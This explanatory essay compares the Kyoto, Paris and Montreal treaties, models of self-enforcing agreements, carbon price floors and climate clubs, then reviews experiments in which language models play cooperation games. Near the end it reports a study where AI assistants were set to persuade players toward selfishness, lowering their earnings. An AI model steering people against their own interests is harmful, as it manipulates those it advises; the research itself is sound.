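States have no government above them, so they have to settle their contributions to protecting the climate or the ozone layer by treaty. Any state can refuse to sign, and a state that signs can usually leave later. The three best-known treaties on global public goods differ quite a lot in how they decide who should do how much.

### Caps, pledges and phase-out dates

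Negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set a cap for each industrialised country on its average yearly greenhouse gas emissions in 2008 to 2012, relative to 1990. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7 and Japan 6. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, which required no cuts because its industry had shrunk after the Soviet Union broke up. Australia and Iceland were allowed to emit more than in 1990, and developing countries had no caps. A country that missed its cap had to make up the excess in the next period with 30 per cent added, but it could escape the penalty by leaving the protocol. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada, which was far above its cap, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

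The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated national targets with pledges that each country writes for itself. The countries share the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Every five years, each country has to submit a new pledge that goes further than its last, a rule known as the ratchet. Nobody can enforce the pledges or the ratchet. Nearly every country joined, though the United States has since left twice.

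The Montreal Protocol of 1987 sets common schedules for cutting the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Industrialised countries first agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. They later agreed to stop using them completely by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010. Members may not trade the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and since 1990 a fund has paid developing countries' extra costs. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

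Of Schmidt and Ockenfels's three kinds of negotiation, the agreed list roughly corresponds to the Kyoto Protocol, individual commitments to the Paris Agreement, and the single minimum to the Montreal Protocol. The match with Montreal is loose because the protocol's members follow two schedules instead of one.

### How far the pledges fall short

UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from this year's UN climate conference, counts 163 parties to the Paris Agreement that had submitted new pledges by 9 November 2026. Participation is therefore high. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with the goal each year in its Emissions Gap Report. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the summary of the October 2026 edition, which Desdemona Despair's blog post *UN Emissions Gap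 Report* (2026) reprints in part. The table shows how much emissions have to fall.

| Cut in global emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries fully keep their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed for the lowest remaining path back to 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

In 2035 the shortfall is 6 billion tonnes for the 2°C path and 16 billion for the 1.5°C path, even if countries also meet the targets they made conditional, for instance on receiving aid. The 1.5°C path is less ambitious than it used to be. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that UNEP now considers a temporary rise above 1.5°C inevitable, so this path first peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C.

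The UN's climate secretariat separately assessed 154 pledges, covering 71 per cent of emissions. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports that these would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent with the conditional targets, when a cut of about 60 per cent is needed. The secretariat measures from 2019 and UNEP from 2025, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the pledges fall far short of the goal in both.

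The ratchet has not closed the gap. IIASA, a research institute that worked on the UNEP report, describes the effect of the new pledges as negligible in *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026). It puts projected warming this century at 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. Those projections are worse than last year's, partly because of changes in which countries take part in the agreement. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.7°C and 2.6°C, and finds that collective action has stalled for five years.

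The latest conference, COP31 in Antalya, ended on 22 November 2026 without its main political agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. They blame the EU for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels that many developing countries wouldn't accept. In both accounts, the conference decides by consensus, so either side could block a text that the other wanted.

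Much of the routine business still went through, and the presidency counted 36 agreed issues (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). But Chatterjee and Kung note that governments could not agree on guidance about the features of national pledges and postponed it to the next session. Countries therefore remain free to write pledges in forms that are hard to compare. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries adopted a common target of getting 35 per cent of their final energy from electricity by 2035. The target is easy to state, but the increase it requires varies widely with each country's starting share.

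### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what a treaty can achieve if no outside power enforces it. Such a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. If a country leaves, the remaining members can punish it by cutting their own emissions less, but they will do so only as far as it suits them.

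Suppose, as a simplified example, that there are 100 identical countries. Each can cut its emissions at a cost of 100, and each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a gain of 30. A country that cuts alone loses 70. If four countries cut together, each gains 120 at a cost of 100. If one of the four left, the other three would gain only 90 each from their cuts and would stop cutting too, so the country that left would lose its profit of 20. None of the four therefore has a reason to leave. A fifth country has no reason to join, because it gets 120 for free by staying out and would be left with only 150 − 100 = 50 if it joined.

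| Gain to every country from one country's cut | Members of the stable treaty | Profit per country if all 100 cut | Share of the possible profit that the treaty achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 2,900 | 4% |
| 3 | 34 | 200 | 34% |
| 1.5 | 67 | 50 | 67% |

A stable treaty has many members only where cooperation brings little benefit. Barrett's own model, in which countries choose how much to cut pollution, gives the same pattern. The pattern also holds when countries interact repeatedly, because the members that would have to punish a deserter by polluting more do better if they forgive it. Barrett later showed that countries may prefer a treaty that requires small cuts from every country to one that requires large cuts from a few. Both outcomes are disappointing, and the Magdeburg experiment on coalitions suggests that real players may be harder to attract with easy terms than theory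 predicts.

A known threshold would change this, as in Barrett's later model of climate catastrophe. If each of the 100 countries lost 500 unless all of them cut emissions, any country that expected the other 99 to cut would pay its 100, at least as long as everyone knew fairly precisely where the threshold lay.

Trade restrictions can do the same job without a threshold. With the figures in the first row of the table, a country that joins the treaty pays 100 and gains 30 from its own cut, a net cost of 70. If members keep cutting whoever else joins, and an outsider loses 2 in trade for every member, then joining is better only if there are already at least 36 members, when staying out would lose the country 72 or more. The advantage of joining grows with each new member. The cooperation problem has become a coordination problem, in which enough countries must join to pass the tipping point.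 Montreal's negotiators wrote a minimum level of participation into the treaty, which took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it.

### One price for every country

Martin Weitzman (2014), in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?*, argued for a common minimum carbon price, which most contributors to *Global Carbon Pricing* also favour, with each government keeping the revenue it collects. A common price is simple to negotiate, and it gives a self-interested country a reason to ask for a higher price, because the others would then have to cut emissions more too.

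Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide. Acting alone, a country that suffers 5 per cent of the damage would charge its emitters only $5 a tonne, because it ignores the other $95. Now suppose all countries charge a common price, and this country makes 5 per cent of the world's cuts. For each extra tonne cut worldwide, it gains $5 and pays for a twentieth of a tonne. It therefore wants the common price to rise until cutting a twentieth of a tonne costs $5, which happens at $100 a tonne.

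| Share of the damage | Share of the world's cuts | Price the country would set alone | Common price it would vote for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | $5 | $100 |
| 2% | 10% | $2 | $20 |
| 10% | 2% | $10 | $500 |

If countries decide by majority vote, they adopt the median country's preferred price. That price is the best one for the world if the median country's share of the damage matches its share of the cuts. The two shares may not match, but even the reluctant country in the second row votes for ten times the price it would charge on its own.

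David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft (2015) made the case to a wider audience in *Price carbon – I will if you will*. The title describes the principle behind the lowest-proposal rule, which Schmidt and Ockenfels tested in Munich with contributions instead of prices.

Poor countries have good reason to object. At $50 a tonne, emitters pay the equivalent of 5 per cent of national income in a country that emits a tonne for every $1,000 it earns, and 1 per cent in a country that emits a fifth as much. The government can return the money, so the real loss is much smaller, but the country with higher emissions for its income still has more adjusting to do and is usually the poorer one. MacKay and the other three want rich countries to pay poorer ones to take part. This is probably necessary, but it complicates the proposal because negotiators then have to agree on the payments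 as well as the price. Finance was one of the main disputes at Antalya, and Carbon Brief reports that governments couldn't decide on a proposed $120 billion target for helping countries adapt.

Compliance with a minimum carbon price is hard to check because governments can offset it by cutting other taxes. A carbon price of $30 a tonne adds about 7 cents to a litre of petrol, so a government that introduces it and cuts fuel duty by 7 cents has met the minimum but left the price of petrol unchanged. Inspectors could add up all the taxes and subsidies on fuel, but then countries that have long taxed petrol heavily for other reasons would claim credit for those taxes. Gollier and Tirole prefer tradable permits partly because of this difficulty.

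Voters may be the largest obstacle, because they notice a carbon tax more than a regulation that costs them the same. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, and in 2018 the French government cancelled a planned carbon tax increase after the yellow-vest protests.

No worldwide carbon price floor exists, but Canada has had one among its provinces. From 2019 the federal government imposed its own carbon price wherever a province's scheme fell short of a national minimum, which rose from 20 Canadian dollars a tonne that year to 95 in 2025. In April 2025 it dropped the charge on consumers' fuel but kept the minimum for industry. A common floor can evidently work where a central government enforces it, though even there part of it was dropped for political reasons.

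The nearest thing to a uniform minimum between states is the minimum tax on corporate profits. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax wherever they operate, and the EU, the UK, Japan and others have since written this into law. If a company pays only 9 per cent in one country, another country may collect the remaining 6 per cent. A country that undercuts the minimum therefore loses revenue without attracting business, which largely removes the advantage of free riding. There is no equally simple arrangement for carbon. A powerful member can also obtain special terms. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the tax's main cross-border charges.

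### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a club whose members charge at least an agreed carbon price at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff need not depend on the carbon in the goods, since its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

In Nordhaus's simulation of 15 world regions, no treaty did much without penalties, which matches Barrett's result. Small tariffs brought in most regions when the target carbon price was low, around $25 a tonne. Higher prices made it harder to keep members, and at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff wasn't enough. Tariffs can therefore make a club both large and ambitious only up to a point. The simulation assumes that outsiders don't retaliate.

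That assumption looks doubtful. The EU already charges importers for the carbon in some goods, a milder measure than Nordhaus's tariff. Chatterjee and Kung list it among the unilateral trade measures that many developing countries objected to at Antalya. Rich countries could reasonably reply that their own factories pay the same price, but a country that has emitted little over its history is unlikely to see that as fair.

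### What three treaties can show

Ozone depletion was a much easier problem than climate change, so comparing the agreements doesn't establish that common schedules and trade penalties work while caps and free pledges don't. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes turned out to be cheap. Before signing, the US government estimated that the benefits of a phase-out would be many times its costs even if America acted alone, so the largest user of the chemicals had little incentive to free-ride. The effect of Montreal's trade ban also can't be separated from that of its fund, because China and India joined only after rich countries had agreed to pay.

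Good compliance is also hard to interpret. The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol to the end of 2012 met their caps, some by buying emission rights from others. But the caps of Russia and its neighbours were too loose from the start to require cuts, and Canada, which would have missed its cap, had withdrawn. States choose which treaties to sign and help write the terms, so a treaty that everyone obeys may have changed their behaviour or only recorded what they already intended to do.

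Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the Paris Agreement. The draft decision at Antalya credited the agreement with significant progress, since some projections before 2015 put warming above 4°C and projections are now about 2.6°C. Over the same years, according to UNEP, solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Cheap solar panels would have cut emissions without a treaty, but the treaty may have helped make them cheap, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to each.

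A single treaty can disprove a general claim. The Montreal Protocol shows that the world's states can accept deep common cuts, and the Paris Agreement shows that a shared goal and near-universal membership don't guarantee pledges that add up to the goal. Ranking treaty designs requires comparison groups, which the treaties lack and experimenters have tried to supply.

### Pledge, review and ratchet in the laboratory

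*Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect in the voluntary provision* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) summarises Barrett and Dannenberg's tests of two of these designs. In an experiment published in 2016, a pledge-and-review process like that of Paris led to at most a small increase in contributions. In a 2022 experiment, players could link a trade agreement to the public good, and cooperation benefited most when the linkage was multilateral. This fits the tipping-point calculation above, in which a penalty from one or two trading partners would not change anyone's decision.

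Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, tested the rule that pledges may only rise. In Magdeburg, 340 participants played in fixed groups of four. Each player received 100 units in each of five rounds, and every unit contributed returned 1 to each member. The first unit a player gave in a round cost 0.4, and the cost rose by 0.04 with each further unit. A selfish player therefore gives 15, where the cost reaches 1, while the group does best if everyone gives 90. Each group played this five-round game five times.

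In some groups players could give any amount in any round. In others they could never give less than in the round before, and in a third set of groups they had to give more each round. The table shows contributions on a scale where 0 per cent is the selfish level of 15 and 100 per cent is the optimum of 90.

| | No ratchet | Never less than before | Always more than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 49% | 11% | 10% |
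| Last round | 29% | 32% | 30% |
| Average of all rounds | 40% | 22% | 20% |
| Units given per group and game | 897 | 635 | 604 |

The ratchet made contributions rise from round to round instead of falling, but players started so low that the groups never made up the loss. By the fifth game, groups that had to give more each time were starting at 2 per cent.

Selfish players should have given the same total under all three rules, so the explanation must lie with players willing to cooperate. A player who gives 60 and sees the others give 20 can drop to 20 in the next round if there is no ratchet, but under a ratchet must keep giving at least 60 until the game ends. Gallier and Sturm attribute the low starts to fear of being exploited in this way, and the data support them to some extent. Players who had given more than their group in one game gave 7 to 9 percentage points less in the next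 under the ratchets, but hardly any less without one.

This seems to contradict Kurzban's real-time game, in which a ban on taking tokens back helped groups whose members saw the lowest contribution. In that game, a player could add a single token, wait a few seconds and see whether the others followed. In Magdeburg, each player had only five moves, and every unit given in the first move committed the player to giving four more. Pledges that governments revise every five years look much more like the Magdeburg game.

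The comparison with Paris is imperfect, because laboratory players couldn't break the ratchet and governments can. Alt and colleagues report that around the Glasgow conference of 2021, more than half of the updated pledges were no more ambitious than the previous ones. A government that expects to get away with repeating its pledge has less reason to start low. The cost of contributing also stayed the same in every round of the experiment, whereas clean energy gets cheaper, which should make governments less afraid of a rising pledge. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a ratchet alone raises contributions, but it can't show that Paris pledges would have been higher without one. Montreal's schedules also tightened over time, but the same change applied to all industrialised countries at once, so a country that moved early didn't commit itself to staying ahead.

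Alt and colleagues tried to fix the ratchet by adding the lowest-proposal rule. Groups of four used the rule to set a minimum for the first round, and from the second round on nobody could give less than before. A binding minimum raised cooperation by about 25 percentage points over the ratchet alone, but a recommended minimum made no significant difference. Members proposed less and gave less on top of the minimum, and when some gave less than the group had agreed, even initially cooperative members cut back.

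The binding minimum raises contributions a lot, but most of the gain only undoes the harm done by the ratchet. If the ratchet groups did about as well as Gallier and Sturm's, a gain of 25 points would take them from about 22 to roughly 47 per cent, compared with 40 for groups with no rules. Every group with a minimum also had a ratchet, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ratchet added anything or whether the minimum would have done better alone.

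The study is also a weak independent check on the earlier finding, because 57 of its 116 groups came from Gallier and Sturm's data, leaving only nine new groups without a ratchet and ten with a ratchet alone. The researchers are pessimistic about policy because sovereign states could easily adopt the recommended minimum, which failed, but could hardly adopt the binding one.

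## Simulations and artificial agents

Experimenters can rarely afford more than a few dozen groups for each version of a game. Simulated players cost almost nothing, so researchers can run thousands of groups and see which strategies survive. Some researchers now also use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as players.

### Strategies that spread by imitation

In an evolutionary simulation, players don't work out their best choice. Each follows a fixed strategy, and from time to time one player compares earnings with another and may copy the other's strategy. Many models set the probability of copying at

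1 / (1 + e^(−d/K))

where d is how much more the other player earned and K is how random the decision is. If K is 0.1, a player copies someone with equal earnings half the time, someone who earned 0.1 more 73 per cent of the time, and someone who earned 0.1 less 27 per cent of the time. Strategies that earn more therefore tend to spread.

Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, used this method to study how many members should have to commit before an agreement takes effect. Their 10,000 players sit on a grid and play the linear game in groups of five, each consisting of a player and the four nearest neighbours. Before the game, every player decides whether to commit to contributing, and the agreement takes effect if enough members do. A strategy specifies whether to commit, whether to contribute if the agreement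 takes effect, and whether to contribute if it doesn't. This gives eight strategies, including some in which a player commits and then cheats.

When cheating carried no penalty, commitments helped only if the agreement required exactly three members. If it required one or two, players who didn't commit did best, because they free rode on agreements and contributed only when there wasn't one. They took over the population and agreements stopped forming, leaving only the ordinary game. If it required four or five, players who committed took over instead. The agreement then always took effect, so players could no longer use commitments to predict who would contribute. With a requirement of three, both committing and non-committing players survived. Some groups had an agreement and others didn't, and players who contributed in only one of these situations avoided some of the exploitation that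 unconditional contributors suffered.

Flores and Han then fined players who committed to contribute but didn't. Heavy fines worked best when the agreement required four or five members, and most players contributed in those cases. Players who refuse to commit avoid the fines, but under a strict requirement a refusal can stop the agreement, and neighbours who contribute only under an agreement then keep their money. With light fines, requiring three or four members sustained some contributions at lower returns than the other requirements did. When they rewarded players who kept their commitments, contributions were high whatever the requirement.

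The results for heavy fines fit the laboratory finding that a rule requiring everyone to join works best once a group has achieved it. They are weaker evidence on whether a group can get that far, because the simulated players started with equal numbers of every strategy, had a very long time to copy one another, and didn't have to pay for the fines. Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of eight and twelve people almost never reached unanimous agreement.

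### Five language models in the collective-risk game

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* reports an October 2026 study in which language models played Milinski's collective-risk game 3,950 times. As in the original, six players with 40 units each had ten rounds to raise a total of 120 units. The researchers chose one model from each of five companies, selecting models that firms might run in large numbers.

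In the simplest design, six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk, from 0 to 100 per cent, with ten games at each level. A group earns the most by giving nothing when the risk is below 50 per cent and raising exactly 120 units when it is higher. Groups that did this would average 25.5 units per player over the eleven levels.

| Model | Players giving exactly 2 in every round | Games reaching the target | Average payoff |
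|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 99.7% | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72% | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 2% | 100% | 5.0 |

At every risk above zero, whether 10 or 90 per cent, players run by any model except Grok gave about 20 units each, an equal share of the target. Human groups in Milinski's experiment reached the target about half the time at 90 per cent and never at 10. Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna lost most of their potential earnings at low risk because they paid for a target that wasn't worth reaching. Grok's groups reached the target early and kept giving. Qwen's players usually gave 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so their groups ended with about 108, just short of the target. At high risk, this leaves players worse off than if nobody had given anything.

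Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Gemini's players kept four times as much as Grok's.

When the risk is zero, a contribution costs the giver money and helps nobody, so neither caution nor generosity can explain it. Four of the five models, all but GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed anyway. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split, but didn't say what the player should aim for. The researchers therefore tried other versions. Removing the hints didn't reduce any model's contributions, and Qwen and Grok gave more without them. Replacing the "climate account" with a plain shared account made little difference at zero risk. Adding a sentence saying that only the player's own final payoff mattered had a much larger effect. The table shows the average number of units each player gave.

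| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk, original wording | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| No risk, neutral wording | 18.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 39.8 |
| No risk, goal stated | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |
| 10% risk, goal stated | 19.8 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 36.7 |
| 90% risk, goal stated | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 38.7 |

With the goal stated, Claude and Gemini stopped giving at zero risk but still gave a full share at 10 per cent risk, where giving nothing would have earned 36 units on average instead of 20. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

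In separate calls that didn't affect the game, the researchers asked which strategy had the higher average payoff: giving 2 in every round and reaching the target, or giving nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they still gave almost the same amount at low and high risk. A very cautious player could also behave this way, because a disaster leaves players with nothing, but caution doesn't explain the contributions at zero risk.

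### Partners who don't match

In another design, one model played with five programmed partners that always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group's average. If the partners always give 0, the target is out of reach, and if they always give 4, they reach it in six rounds without the model's help. The best choice in both cases is to give nothing, but no model did so for a whole game. The models played 186 of the 1,000 games with programmed partners perfectly, all in situations where the best choice was an equal share.

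Early contributions may be reasonable because a player can't yet know what its partners will do, but contributions made after the outcome is certain are not. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 1 unit or less after that point. Qwen gave 12 more units after the target was out of reach and 8 after the group had met it, while Grok gave 11 and 16, respectively.

The researchers also mixed two models in the same group, in every ratio from 1:5 to 5:1. Groups of six Gemini players never missed the target, but when Qwen replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. When a group needed one more round of equal shares to reach the target, Qwen gave nothing in the last round 92 per cent of the time. Five partners who each give exactly 20 leave no margin to make up for this. Groups of Claude or Grok players coped with a Qwen partner because they gave more than they needed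 to. The researchers calculated that if every Qwen player had given 2 in the last round, 92 per cent of the 323 failed mixed groups that included Qwen would have succeeded, assuming the other players made the same choices.

Generous partners also changed how much the others gave. In a group with five Grok players, GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units, and Claude and Gemini stopped contributing once the target was secure.

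The same games show what might happen if users switched to whichever model earned more. Within a group, a player who gives less always ends up with at least as much as one who gives more, because the group succeeds or fails together. Qwen therefore did best in a simulated population of six, which is a single group. At a 90 per cent risk, the models that spread this way reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for models picked at random. In a population of 30, players also compete with members of other groups, so a player who causes its own group to fail is at a disadvantage. Gemini did best there at risks of 50 and 90 per cent, and Qwen at 10 per cent.

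These results come from five models playing one game in English, with ten runs in most conditions. The researchers tested only one sentence stating the goal, and only in groups of identical models. They didn't show players the running total, so some of the late contributions may be due to arithmetic errors.

### Telling a habit from coordination

Six copies of a model that always gives 2 will reach the target in every game, and so will six players who have weighed the risk and expect one another to contribute an equal share. Researchers can tell these groups apart by changing something that should change the best contribution, then checking whether the players' contributions change too. For example, they can set the risk to zero or add partners who make further giving pointless.

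By this test, the equal split in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* was mostly a habit, because it barely changed with the size of the risk. However, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave little or nothing once the outcome was certain, and Claude and Gemini also nearly stopped giving at zero risk when the instructions gave them a goal. Some of the giving at zero risk may therefore reflect how a model interprets instructions that don't state a goal.

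A habit can still coordinate a group if everyone shares it, and an equal split works as a focal point for people in the same way. In the 28-day experiment in Spain, many participants gave an equal share whatever the others did. The habit fails when the target isn't worth reaching, or when one player habitually gives slightly too little.

Agreement may also fail when players are unequal. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* everyone had the same 40 units, so an equal split suited everyone. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies two agents that earn nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays them 4 and 1, and the other pays them 2 each. An agent that maximises the total picks the first, while one that protects the worse-off party picks the second. If two companies separately train their agents on these two norms,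 the agents can fail to agree even though both would gain from either option. Stastny and colleagues found that agents able to follow more than one norm cooperated significantly more, but this flexibility also makes an agent easier to exploit.

### Reasoning, numbers and information

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make models contribute more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a linear game for 15 rounds. Some of the models tested were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each round, players chose between a group whose members could punish or reward one another and a group without these powers, then decided how much of their 20 tokens to contribute. Each player would earn 52 tokens per round if all contributed fully in the group with sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributed. The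 table shows six of the nine models and settings the researchers tested.

| Model | Average contribution | Share giving 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

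The reasoning models clearly contributed less than the others, but the comparison doesn't show that reasoning was the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. Within o3-mini, higher reasoning effort was associated with higher average contributions, although results at high effort varied widely. o3-mini also earned less than players do when nobody contributes, probably because punishment destroyed more than the extra contributions produced. All of these models are now old.

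In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents. Asking a model for every move would have been expensive, so they had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies and turn them into code. Half of the instructions asked for a strategy that served the group and half for a selfish one. They then simulated 512 users who could switch to the model and instruction chosen by users who earned more. The table shows the population after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is measured from 0 per cent (the worst possible outcome) to 100 per cent (the best).

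| | Groups of 4: users serving the group | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: users serving the group | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear game | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold game | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource, such as a forest | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The large groups did much worse in all three games. In the linear game, this may be partly due to the lower return on giving rather than the number of players, since a contribution returned half its cost to the giver in a group of four but only 3 per cent in a group of 64. At similar returns, people in Weimann and colleagues' large groups gave far more than nothing, although their giving also fell over time. In Willis and colleagues' model, users cared only about earnings and agents couldn't communicate, so it shows a risk of imitation but doesn't predict what real users will do.

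Seeing what others do can also lower contributions. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, play six games for 20 rounds. The researchers controlled how many of the others' past choices each player could see. In the linear game, groups earned the most when players saw only a summary of the group's last result. When players saw more, they copied one another's low contributions.

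Information had mixed effects in a threshold game. The group's total earnings, with later rounds counting for slightly less, were 3,628 with no links between players, 3,057 with 40 links, 3,572 with 70, and 2,793 when everyone could see everyone else. Ilami and Heydari suggest that information spreads free riding but also helps players coordinate to reach the target. That is plausible, but they ran only twelve groups at each level, and results varied most around the recovery at 70 links. Who saw whom also mattered, and groups did worst when they were split into two clusters with few links between them, perhaps because each cluster settled into its own low contributions.

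### Training agents on a shared reward

Models might cooperate better if their training rewarded the group's success. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model, to work in organisations of up to nine agents that all received the same reward. They tested it at several points in training on games it had not been trained on.

In a public good game without punishment, the agents gave 49 per cent of their money at step 50 of training and 81 per cent at step 100. Their contributions then fell to 31 per cent at step 150 and recovered only to about half by step 200. From step 150 on, 71 per cent of games ended with a final round in which nobody contributed, compared with 23 per cent at step 100. When agents could punish one another, they gave 94 to 97 per cent throughout training.

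Contributions may have fallen because the agents became more selfish or because they trusted one another less. Another game gives some evidence that they trusted one another less. Eight agents each chose between a guaranteed 4 tokens and a larger reward that required at least six of them to choose it. The share choosing the larger reward fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payment more often, but they did not mention self-interest more often. This looks like the weakest-link game, where people hold back because they can't be sure of the others. But written reasoning isn't a perfect record of why a model makes a choice, and these results come from a single training run.

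### People and machines together

In an experiment published in 2022, Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues let participants in a collective-risk game delegate their choices to a programmed agent. These groups reached the target more often than groups of people who made their own choices, as *Cooperation Without Adaptation* also notes. The benefit was smaller when people and agents played in the same group. Participants wrongly expected the agents to give less than people would. The researchers suggest that delegation works as a commitment device, because a player who has chosen a programme can't later give in to temptation or stop contributing out of anger. However, the player also can't respond to an unexpected shortfall.

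A few programmed agents might also influence the people around them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews evolutionary models in which a small share of agents who always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation, though this depends on how strongly players respond to differences in earnings. It also describes an experiment in which people with self-interested tendencies kept cooperating when some players consistently cooperated.

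Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested groups of three people and one programmed player in a ten-round linear game with *a* = 0.375. The programme always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Some participants were told the fourth player was a human and others that it was an AI, but none were told how it would play. After each round they saw only the group's total contribution.

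The 236 participants gave 40 to 50 of their 100 tokens at first and 30 to 40 at the end. On average, those with a partner labelled "AI" gave 0.4 tokens less than those with one labelled "human", and the researchers' test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens either way. That margin is probably too narrow, because the test treated participants as independent although three people in each group reacted to one another. The programme's behaviour also made no significant difference, even when it gave nothing. Participants couldn't see who had given what, so they may never have noticed a generous or selfish partner. Mutzner and colleagues accept that the label might matter if people could see individual contributions. In an earlier experiment they cite, people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

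Machines can also advise people instead of playing. Several experiments found that AI advice had little or no effect on cooperation. One of them, *Norms in Conflict* (Qiao, Tabarrok, Zubrickas and Cason, 2026), examines why AI advisers fail to improve coordination. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) argues that such advisers mostly supplied information, and tests persuasion instead.

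The 1,283 participants played in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, every player had 10 tokens, and the group had to contribute an average of 6 per player to avoid an 80 per cent risk of losing the rest. Some players read a fixed message before confirming their choice. Others chatted with an AI assistant that encouraged them to give either more or less, sometimes with arguments tailored to how much they cared about other people's payoffs.

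| Advice | Rounds in which the group reached the target, out of 5 | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| AI encouraging cooperation | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| The same, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| AI encouraging selfishness | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| The same, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The cooperative advice worked mainly in the first round and then faded, while the selfish advice had an effect throughout. The selfish advice also left the people who received it poorer, because everyone in a group got the same kind of advice and the group then missed its target. Møller and colleagues conclude that AI can more easily entrench selfishness than cooperation. However, the selfish assistant typically suggested giving 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative one suggested giving only 1 token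 more. Groups without advice were also already giving slightly more than they needed, so they had little reason to raise their contributions.

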